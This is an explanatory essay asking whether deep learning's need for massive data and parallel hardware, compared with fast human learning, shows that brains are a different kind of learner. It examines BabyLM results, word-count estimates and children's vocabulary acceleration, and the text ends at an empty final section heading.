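# Why deep learning needs massive data and parallel hardware, and whether single-trial learning in brains points to a different kind of learner

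## The argument and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image recognition and game-playing programs. Engineers start with a program that has a very large number of adjustable settings. They show it a very large number of examples, and an automatic procedure changes the settings until the program's outputs are good. The method works well, but it uses a great deal of data, hardware and electricity. For about a decade, some cognitive scientists and AI researchers have compared these requirements with the way people learn, and some of them have concluded that the brain is a different kind of learner, which engineers should copy.

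A small child who sees a kangaroo in a picture book and hears an adult name it can soon point to the right animal. *Learning fast and slow* (Meister, 2022) uses this sort of book as an example and notes that children and adults acquire a new word after meeting it in context only a few times. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns "kangaroo" by predicting the next word in a huge mass of text, and each sentence about kangaroos changes its settings only slightly. The child and the model end up with rather different knowledge, since the child can recognise the animal and the model can produce pages about marsupials. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Laura Schulz considers language as a whole. She likens the gap between the training data of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and what a child receives to the gap between the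 population of Tokyo and the number of people in one room.

### Networks and how they train

A **neural network** is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the idea to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as switches that are either on or off and argued that networks of them could do simple calculations. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers.

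The weights are the network's **parameters**, numbers whose values are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. Large networks have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025).

The **loss** is a number that measures how badly a model predicts, and training lowers it. For a language model, the usual loss on one word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9, it is about 0.11.

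**Gradient descent** lowers the loss by many small changes to the parameters. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Every step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient, and η for a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has a single parameter *w* and predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, and the loss is the squared error. The only example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, so the right value of *w* is 3. Starting from *w* = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step takes *w* to 1.8 and the loss to 5.76, and the second takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Each further step moves *w* part of the remaining distance to 3.

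**Backpropagation** is the procedure that finds the slopes in a network of many layers. It runs an example forward through the network and measures the loss. It then works back from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. One pass forward and one pass back give the slopes for every parameter, which is why training is practical even with billions of them.

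### Language models, chips and brains

A language model reads text in **tokens**, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into several tokens.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of data. For ChatGPT, this data was hundreds of billions of words from the internet, according to Quanta Magazine. Later stages adapt the pretrained model for particular uses.

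One of those later stages is **reinforcement learning**, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the simple version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model gets a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps to reach a solution, and receives a grade, which then serves as the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing from the attempt until it receives the grade.

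A **graphics processor**, or GPU, is a chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. Its thousands of small arithmetic units work at the same time. This suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers, and it can be split into many small calculations that do not depend on one another.

A **synapse** is the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. Its strength can change with experience, and neuroscientists widely regard such changes as a main way the brain stores what it has learned. People therefore often compare synapses with parameters, though a synapse is a living structure and much more complex than a single number.

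### The five claims

Put together from its various versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Deep learning needs far more examples than people do.
2. It needs hardware that performs huge numbers of operations at once.
3. This makes it costly, above all because data must travel between memory and processor.
4. People often learn from a few trials or one, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts.
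5. So the brain is a different kind of learner, and designers should build that kind.

The second claim depends on the first. Training runs every example through a very large set of parameters and then adjusts the parameters, so more examples require more arithmetic. Only hardware that does much of this arithmetic in parallel can finish in a reasonable time.

The third is about how computers are laid out. Most designs since the 1940s keep memory separate from the processor and connect the two by a channel. When a program does little work on each number it fetches, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The computer scientist John Backus discussed this problem in a 1977 lecture as the "von Neumann bottleneck". A network with billions of parameters has to fetch a lot of data. Memory and processing are much less clearly separated in the brain, since a synapse both stores a connection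 strength and takes part in the computation.

Writers on the brain's energy efficiency usually compare it with AI's in everyday terms. Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) compares a brain that uses less power than a light bulb with AI systems that "guzzle electricity" for the same tasks. Psychiatric Times (2026) attributes the brain's efficiency to dense packing and sparse activation, in which only a small part of the system is active at a time. It also points out that a chatbot's software is separate from its hardware.

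### Early statements

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016; published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017), makes the best-known argument about deep learning's need for data. They called neural networks "notoriously data hungry". A child may need only a few examples to learn what counts as a hairbrush or a pineapple, they wrote, whereas ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, supplies hundreds or thousands of examples of each category.

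Their most detailed comparison concerns Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DeepMind had trained a network, the DQN, to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, using the screen's pixels and the score as input. The network played Frostbite for about 924 hours, yet scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83 per cent of the gamer's score, but after its first two hours it was below 3.5 per cent, barely above the roughly 1.5 per cent that random play achieves. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and then matched or beat the gamer's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test with two players, both of whom were familiar with the question.

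Lake and colleagues' conclusion from the learning curves is more careful than the fifth claim. They suggested that people and the network may be learning "different kinds of knowledge, using different learning mechanisms, or both". Only a different mechanism would make the brain a different kind of learner in the sense of following another procedure. They proposed adding ingredients that they thought networks lacked, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's goals, models of cause and effect, and the ability to build new concepts out of old parts. They left open whether people are born with these or acquire them, and they thought that deep learning could incorporate them.

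The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, put data hunger first in a list of ten concerns. Marcus gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can immediately tell whether they, their best friend or their parents have a schmister. Marcus attributed this to a capacity to represent abstract relationships between variables, as in algebra, and saw no mechanism in the deep learning of the time for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. (Language models that can apply a definition given in a prompt came later.) Deep learning worked best, according to Marcus, with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. By contrast, seven-month-old infants learned simple language-like rules in two minutes in a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues.

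Marcus did not want to abandon deep learning either. Marcus proposed combining it with older AI techniques that manipulate explicit symbols, and taking hints from psychology. Marcus thought it was premature to copy the brain itself, because neuroscientists did not yet know enough to reverse-engineer it.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

By the middle of the 2020s, language models had become far more capable, and people who had built or closely followed them renewed the complaint about data. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the pretraining data knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. In June 2026, Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a leading model's training data is close to a million times the number of words a person takes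 in over a lifetime. Patel concluded that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether", meaning that their performance improves with data according to a different relationship, which larger versions of present models would not reach.

Investors have backed something close to the fifth claim. The start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in seed funding at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard University's *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that its plans may include replacing gradient descent. A second company, Core Automation, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that need 100 times less data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency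 gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison on which these plans rest.

### From the first four claims to the fifth

The fifth claim could be false even if the first four are true. Two copies of a network could have the same layers and training procedure, but one might train for years on hundreds of video games while the other gets no training before both start on Frostbite. If the experienced copy gets good within an hour and the fresh one needs 900 hours, an observer who counts only the hours spent on Frostbite will mistake them for two kinds of learner, when they differ only in their earlier training.

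One reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper made nearly this objection, saying that a human player comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed. People never start from scratch, they replied, "and that is the secret to their success". They thought this strengthened the case for giving machines a similarly rich starting point. That is a reason to change what a network knows when it begins a task, but perhaps not how it learns. Children also choose what to explore and what to ask about, whereas a model in pretraining doesn't choose its data. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that this freedom could account for much of the gap.

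The brain's low power use also doesn't settle what sort of learner it is. The same training procedure can run on an old chip or on a new one that uses a tenth of the electricity. The brain's use of only twenty watts is evidence about its hardware, and an engineer might copy that hardware, for instance by placing memory and arithmetic together, while still training with gradient descent.

The fifth claim also contains a "should", which needs separate support even if the brain does learn differently. Lake and colleagues quote a well-known AI textbook's account of how the Wright brothers succeeded after they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Patel thinks the difference between people and models is real and very large, but gives an economic reason to doubt that it always matters. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent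 programmer would never earn back the cost of the training. A developer can train a model on those repositories once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

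## How sample efficiency is measured, and how large the gap is

A learner's **sample efficiency** is measured by *n*(ε, *T*, *s*), the smallest number of examples it needs to reach an error rate of ε or less on task *T* when it starts in state *s*. A smaller *n* means greater efficiency. To compare a network with a person, we divide the network's *n* by the person's. The ratio is meaningful only if ε and *T* are the same for both and what each knew at the start is stated.

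Changing the target error rate alone can change the amount of data needed tenfold. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports results for GPT-BERT, a small language model designed to learn from little text. It picks the grammatical sentence out of a pair 81 per cent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent of the time after 100 million. So it needs 10 million words if 81 per cent counts as success, and 100 million if the target is 86 per cent. None of the models reviewed matched an individual human, at about 90 per cent, on 100 million words or fewer, so there is no figure for that target. The task matters as much. On a test about turning statements into questions, other small models do hardly better than guessing after training on either 10 million or 50 million words. The starting point also matters.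 The two copies of a network in the Frostbite example differed only in their starting point, and one needed an hour while the other needed 900.

Measuring sample efficiency also requires a rule for counting examples. A model that reads the same 100 million words ten times has seen 100 million words, or a billion if repeats count.

In 2019, the computer scientist François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to experience and priors. A prior is anything a learner brings to a task that makes some answers more likely before it sees any data. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, argues from this definition that the data gap between people and machines is a difference in kind, even though the token counts are only order-of-magnitude estimates. That seems too quick, because if efficiency is relative to priors, we can infer little from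 a raw count of data until somebody has measured the priors.

### Total and marginal

**Total sample efficiency** counts all the data a learner has received since birth or, for a network, since its parameters were random numbers. **Marginal sample efficiency** counts only the additional data that an already trained learner needs to acquire one more skill. A learner could be poor on the first measure and good on the second, and many disputes about the gap come from comparing one learner's total with the other's marginal figure.

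Patel argues that models do badly on both. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes, even for a model that has finished pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would practise a textbook problem once or twice.

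This is evidence about what companies buy. To show what a model needs, someone would have to cut the supply until the skill failed to appear, and Patel reports no such trial. A company that sells a model to millions of people may also want a much lower error rate than a student reaches after two practice problems. Another of Patel's examples mixes the two measures. People learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. The human figure is marginal, because those people have already spent decades moving objects around.

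### Counting words

For total efficiency the usual comparison is in words. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is about 100,000 at 20 trillion tokens and about a million at 200 trillion, so Patel's "close to a million fold" is the upper end of the range under these assumptions. Tokens are shorter than words, so counting the training data in words lowers these ratios by a quarter.

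The assumed rate of 2,000 words an hour is high for a small child. It comes to 960,000 words a month, near the top of the range of 100,000 to a million that Frank (2026) reports in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. A person who stayed at the bottom of that range for 18 years would take in only about 22 million words, and every ratio would be about ten times larger.

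Other researchers get smaller gaps because they stop the count at a different age or compare with a smaller model. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) compare the 100 million to a billion words a person encounters by age 13 with roughly 10 trillion for a modern model, a ratio of 10,000 to 100,000. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a gap of three or four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times.

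All these ratios compare what two learners were exposed to, and none of them holds the task or the error rate constant. A leading model can write software, summarise case law and translate between dozens of languages, which an 18-year-old usually can't do, but an 18-year-old can do other things that the model can't. The word counts don't show how many tokens a model would need to match an 18-year-old on tasks that 18-year-olds do. For grammar, the child's count should probably stop much earlier. Bazin and colleagues cite research in which children process sentences like adults by the age of five, after about 50 million words. The model's count should then stop when it judges grammar equally well, which may be long before the end of its training. The counts also leave out whatever evolution built into the child.

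### Counting what the senses take in

A count of words leaves out the other things children see, hear and touch while they learn to talk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated the visual data in lecture slides at Harvard in 2024. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. At 10 bytes a second per fibre, they carry about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in the first four years. LeCun compared this with a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

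LeCun's rate per fibre is almost certainly too high. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, and their results suggest about 10 *bits* a second per fibre for people, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also look at much the same scene, so the second may add only a fifth to what the first supplies. With a million fibres per eye and about 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the corrected count is

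1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A large text corpus in 2026 has about 40 trillion tokens. If each token carries 4 bits of information, the corpus holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the 12-year-old has received 15 times as many. If each token instead counts as the 16 bits it takes up on a disk, the ratio is about 4. Both ratios overstate the child's lead, because a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next and because many models now also train on images and video, which these figures leave out.

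Patel also includes sensory data, but puts it at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from birth to adulthood. The retinal count, at 4 bits per token, comes to 600 trillion by age 12. These two estimates of the same thing differ by a factor of at least several hundred, so they are not much use for deciding whether the child or the model has had more data. Neither estimate measures how much of the signal in the optic nerve a learner could use, which is hard to determine.

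A better argument is Patel's observation that blind and deaf people lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel cites no study for this, though it is hardly controversial. LeCun's figure and its correction both count visual data, and a child blind from birth gets almost none. If billions of visual tokens made people learn quickly, such a child should be far behind in every subject. Blind children do still hear, touch and move, and they can handle things and feel what happens. So the observation is strong evidence against the volume of visual input as the explanation for fast learning, but only weak evidence against sensory experience in general.

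Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This claim is less secure, because a deaf child whose parents sign is exposed to signed language for much of the day, and Patel doesn't count how much.

### Language models on a child's ration of words

Researchers can avoid much of this arithmetic by giving a model roughly as much language as a child gets and testing what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023, with research groups training models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' corpus for the larger track includes 29 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with young children. The rest is mainly children's books, film subtitles, everyday dialogue and simplified Wikipedia articles. Entrants may use other text within the limit.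 *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept both limits for the 2026 round and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Twenty paid human judges, who each saw 335 pairs, scored about 90 per cent. Pooling their answers raises the score to 96 per cent.

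GPT-BERT's 86 per cent is the best result Bazin and colleagues found in this range. They also note that increasing the data tenfold, from 10 million words to 100 million, helps less than one might expect. Models improve somewhat on constructions they already handle and hardly at all on those they don't. An ordinary GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design that predicts each word only from the words before it, scores 75 per cent after training on 100 million words.

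Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compared the 2025 entries with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. Some of the small models did about as well as Llama on BLiMP, so learning the sort of grammar BLiMP tests doesn't require trillions of tokens. I think this is the most useful result in the series for judging the gap, because the task and the scores are roughly equal and the smaller learner used less than a ten-thousandth of the text.

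The small models do much worse on other tests. They scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of reading comprehension and inference tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study by Askari and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant answer. Progress may also be slowing. In the 100-million-word track, no 2025 entry beat the baseline results of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, on the combined language tasks.

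Even within grammar, models trained on small corpora fail to learn some constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the "is" of the main clause to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" This rule depends on the structure of the sentence. A learner who simply moved the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long argued from this case that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules. Models trained on CHILDES did not prefer the structural rule, and Bazin and colleagues report near-chance scores on question formation for every corpus size up to 50 million words.

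How one interprets BabyLM therefore depends on which tests one considers important. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include the contest's organisers, conclude that its first round showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still require "inhuman amounts of data". Both descriptions fit the results, and they agree that the size of the gap varies enormously from one part of language to another, which the raw counts don't show.

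Repetition is one of two kinds of hidden data that make the small models look better than they should. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes over the corpus, which comes to a billion words of exposure in the larger track. That is nearly five times Patel's figure of 210 million words for an 18-year-old, and 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. The organisers had earlier defended repeated passes by arguing that people can return to their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this as an account of how children learn syntax.

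The other is help from larger models. A third of the text GPT-BERT trained on for its best scores came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a language model. The contest's interaction track is built around such help. Mayer Martins and colleagues, who won it in 2025, had a small model repeatedly complete the opening of a fairy tale. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters marked each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and the small model trained on the marks by reinforcement learning. After 90 million words of ordinary pretraining and a million words of this feedback, its average mark was higher than that of a model with no feedback and 500 million words of pretraining, 410 million more than its own.

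This is a large reduction, but it doesn't count everything used in training. The small model wrote 331,200 stories for the teacher to score, and the text Meta used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the limit. The teacher's scores were also both the training signal and the measure of success. Most of the standard language scores barely changed, although the score on a test of keeping track of objects rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. Children have teachers too, and a child's word count doesn't include the parents' education. The result may reflect how informative feedback is, compared with text, more than how efficiently the small model learns.

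### Models trained on individual children's recordings

BabyLM's corpora are mixtures that no single child heard. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. They trained separate models on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, on mixtures, and on all the families together. The models received only the transcripts, not the video.

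On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, where guessing scores 50 per cent, GPT-2 models each trained on speech from one family (142,000 tokens on average) scored an average of 55 per cent. The model trained on the family with the most speech (726,000 tokens) scored 58 per cent, and the one trained on all 20 families together (2.8 million tokens) scored 67 per cent. Scores for knowledge of word meanings rose much more slowly with more data, and scores on a test of everyday knowledge about the world stayed at chance throughout.

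The last result doesn't rule out that a model could learn about the world from a child's experience. Frank's upper estimate for what a child hears by age three is 30 to 40 million words, and the transcripts from all 20 families total less than a tenth of that. The transcripts also leave out what a child sees, such as the steam when a parent says "careful, it's hot." The study does show that the source of the words matters. Some families' speech made better training data than others', for reasons beyond quantity, and models trained on simple dialogues written by GPT-4 improved faster on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on real conversations.

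Vision has fewer results of this kind. Orhan (2021) estimated that networks trained on unlabelled images would need orders of magnitude more visual experience than people get to match human object recognition in realistic scenes.

### Do children speed up?

A single ratio holds only if the child learns at a steady rate. Frank tested this for vocabulary using data on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents had completed a standard checklist at least three times, marking the words their child said.

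Frank starts from an existing idea, the accumulator. Each word is a bucket, every time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child knows the word. In the version that Frank fitted, the probability that child *i* says word *j* is

P = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where δⱼ is the difficulty of the word and θᵢ the ability of the child (θ has nothing to do with a network's parameters here). Ability grows with age *t*:

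θᵢ(*t*) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

*H* is a constant for waking hours, *a*₀ is a fixed reference age, and ξᵢ is the child's efficiency at that age. The important term is κᵢ, the acceleration. Together, the two formulas make the odds that a child says a given word proportional to *t* raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, each drop adds the same amount of evidence, so evidence builds up in proportion to age, but if κ is greater than 1, later drops add more.

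The estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. If a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying some word at 20 months, the chance at 24 months would be about 12 per cent with κ at 1 and about 43 per cent with κ at 10.6. In Frank's fitted distribution, κ is above 1 for 99.5 per cent of children. Versions of the model without acceleration fitted much worse and implied that children would learn many common early words only in adolescence.

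A child therefore needs fewer exposures per word with age. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Critiques of deep learning often cite a child who needs only a few examples. That description fits the preschooler, but toddlers are human learners too, and they are not especially efficient.

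Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of English speech from CHILDES, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Frank tracked the model's loss on each word during training and fitted an S-shaped curve, whose steepness is in the same units as κ. The values clustered around 1. Because this training repeated the same text, Frank also trained separate models on samples ranging from half a million to 24 million words. They showed no acceleration either.

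This agrees with the usual formula for how a language model's loss depends on its data:

*L* = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

*D* is the amount of text, *E* is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of language, and *B* and β are constants. Each doubling of *D* removes the same share of the loss above *E*. If β were 0.3, that share would be about 19 per cent, both from 1 million words to 2 million and from 10 million to 20 million. Frank found that for children, the share grew.

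The study has limits, and Frank acknowledges several of them. Its evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment that varied what children heard. Parents reported what their children said, so an exponent of 10 or more includes improvements in speaking as well as in knowing words. A one-year-old may understand "spoon" months before they can pronounce it, whereas a language model doesn't have to learn pronunciation. The formula also uses the child's age instead of a direct count of words heard. Frank doesn't think that changes in the amount or order of speech explain the acceleration, partly because parents don't usually tune their speech closely to the child's level and because putting easier text first doesn't reliably help models.

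Two main explanations remain. Children's memory and processing speed mature, so they learn more from each sentence. They also learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Only the second has an obvious counterpart in a network, and small GPT-2 models are poorly suited to testing for it. Larger models can learn a new word from a few uses in a prompt, but typically after training on far more text than a child receives. So the finding is that learning doesn't accelerate in small models trained in the standard way on about as many words as a three-year-old has heard. It would be interesting to measure κ for a model trained on a thousand times as many words.

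### New objects from 36 pictures

A direct test of marginal efficiency gives both learners a comparable start and then the same new examples. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) came close to this in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, which trained people and networks to sort pictures of invented objects into three families. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for an adult's visual experience. People and networks then went through the same 36 labelled images six times and took a test on 51 new images after each round.

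By the sixth round, people classified 75 per cent of the new images correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Three older networks averaged 75 per cent in their best round, and three newer ones averaged 83 per cent. Huber and colleagues measured data efficiency as the gain in test accuracy per training image, and found people and networks about equally efficient.

People were about as good on new images as on the training images from the beginning, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points. The networks learned the training images first, and their scores on new images trailed by 5 to 26 points, depending on the network. Huber and colleagues call this a **generalisation lag**. Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how long the lag would be.

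The claim of equal efficiency needs qualifying. Twelve people took part, but the analysis covers only the seven who started at chance and clearly improved, which makes people look more efficient. The analysis also uses each network's best round, which favours the networks because some got worse at the end. People saw each image for only 0.3 seconds before a patch of visual noise replaced it, and might have done better with a longer look. The result also doesn't extend to the smallest samples. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who also gave people and pretrained networks new objects to tell apart, found that the networks generalised less well than people after one or a few examples.

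## Why training by gradient descent needs so many examples

A network starts training with random parameters, so gradient descent has to get nearly all the information in the trained parameters from the examples. This takes many examples for four main reasons, three of which apply to pretraining and the fourth to reinforcement learning.

### Too many possible answers

Suppose a learner has to sort objects into two classes using ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the object is red or has legs. There are 1,024 possible objects. If the learner considers every conceivable rule equally likely, a labelled object shows only its own class, because half the remaining rules put any unseen object in one class and half put it in the other. The learner therefore needs all 1,024 examples. If it knows in advance that only one feature matters, it has 20 candidate rules, and five well-chosen objects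 are enough to find the right one. In both cases the learner crosses out the rules that don't fit, so the prior knowledge alone cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 200.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Their layers and training procedure make some functions much easier to learn than others, and without this bias they could not classify new photographs. But a general-purpose network's prior is weak compared with that of a learner who already knows what kind of rule to look for.

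*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random walks around a graph of about 8,000 points joined by some 50,000 links. The model had to predict the next point in each walk, which depends only on the current one. Someone who knows this can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each point follows each other point. With this method, the excess loss (the loss above the unavoidable minimum) falls in proportion to 1/*D*, where *D* is the amount of data, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times more data. The transformer had to learn that only the current point matters as well as learn the probabilities. Its excess loss fell roughly as 1/*D*^0.75, so the same reduction took more than 20 times more data. For small transformers trained on web text, the exponent was about 0.5, which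 means a tenfold reduction takes about 100 times more data. The weak prior may not be the only reason for the slower rate, since the transformer also had to find its answer by gradient descent.

### Small steps and forgetting

A network uses the same parameters for many different answers, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others. For example, suppose a network with two parameters predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It has learned fact A, that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and both its parameters are 1. It is then trained on fact B, that the input (1, 0) should give 5, but its current output is 1. One large step of gradient descent corrects this by raising *w*₁ to 5, but the output for A is now 6 instead of 2.

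This is a small example of **catastrophic forgetting**, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned earlier. The network can store both facts, since *w*₁ = 5 and *w*₂ = −3 gets both right. To find those values, training has to alternate between A and B. If it corrects each one completely, every round halves the error that remains on A. After nine more rounds, the error is below 0.01, and the network has seen each fact about ten times to set two numbers. If the two inputs had not overlapped, one step for each fact would have been enough.

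Engineers avoid most forgetting in large networks by shuffling all the training material together, so that old material keeps coming back, and by adjusting the network only slightly for each example. As a result, one sentence about a fact has little effect. Brains seem to protect old memories partly by storing new events separately at first. Training a network on separate tasks in turn often goes badly. DeepMind had hoped that what its Atari system learned on one game would help it with others, but training on one game usually impeded learning another, according to Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

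Steps also have to be small because single examples are misleading. A sentence about a dog called Rex pushes the model towards predicting "Rex" after "the dog's name is", which is wrong for most other dogs. Averaging the gradient over a batch of examples cancels much of this noise, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, assume that the usable step size also grows with the square root of the batch size. A batch four times as large then allows steps only twice as long, so training uses twice as many examples to cover the same distance.

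Each example also has less effect as the model improves. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. When the correct token has probability *p*, gradient descent pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.75 when *p* is 0.25, 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Liu and Gore argue that because the updates shrink in this way, the excess loss from incomplete training falls as the cube root of training time, almost regardless of the data. On their account, pretraining is limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of text. If so, training on the same text again could replace some of the new data.

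### Rare facts

Most facts appear rarely in a model's training text, so the model has few chances to learn them. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained eight models, covering four designs at two sizes (roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters), on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. To estimate how often the text stated a fact, they counted the sentences that mentioned both of its parts, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing". They then tested the models by having them rank several possible answers to each question.

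On facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, the models were right 26 to 33 per cent of the time. On more frequent facts they were right 79 to 89 per cent of the time. Christoph and colleagues also fitted a formula for the probability of a correct answer after *x* sentences:

P = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how efficiently a model learns facts, and it ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. By this formula, the most efficient model, a Llama design with 360 million parameters, needs about 110 sentences to have an even chance of getting a fact right. The least efficient, a GPT-2 with 209 million parameters, needs about 840.

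These figures are rough because counting sentences that contain both names includes some that don't state the fact and misses some text that does. The formula also fits poorly at the top of the range, where it gives the best model a 62 per cent chance at 1,024 sentences, but that model scored 85 per cent on facts at or above that frequency. Still, the study shows that a single mention usually isn't enough for models of this size. Within each design, the larger model did better on rare facts, while size made no consistent difference on common ones.

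Rare facts could also explain why progress slows as data grows. Suppose a model learns any fact that appears at least 100 times in its training text, and the *k*-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.5. With eight times as much text, four times as many facts reach the threshold. But the additional facts are rarer, so the share of all mentions that involve facts the model hasn't learned only halves. The formula *L* = *E* + *B*/*D*^β describes this pattern when β = 1/3.

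Barkeshli and colleagues found that the rarity of facts can't be the whole explanation. In their random graph, no point was much more common than the others, yet excess loss still fell in proportion to a fixed power of the amount of data (a power law). Rarity explains why obscure knowledge takes so much text, but the general slowing of progress probably has other causes too.

### One grade per attempt

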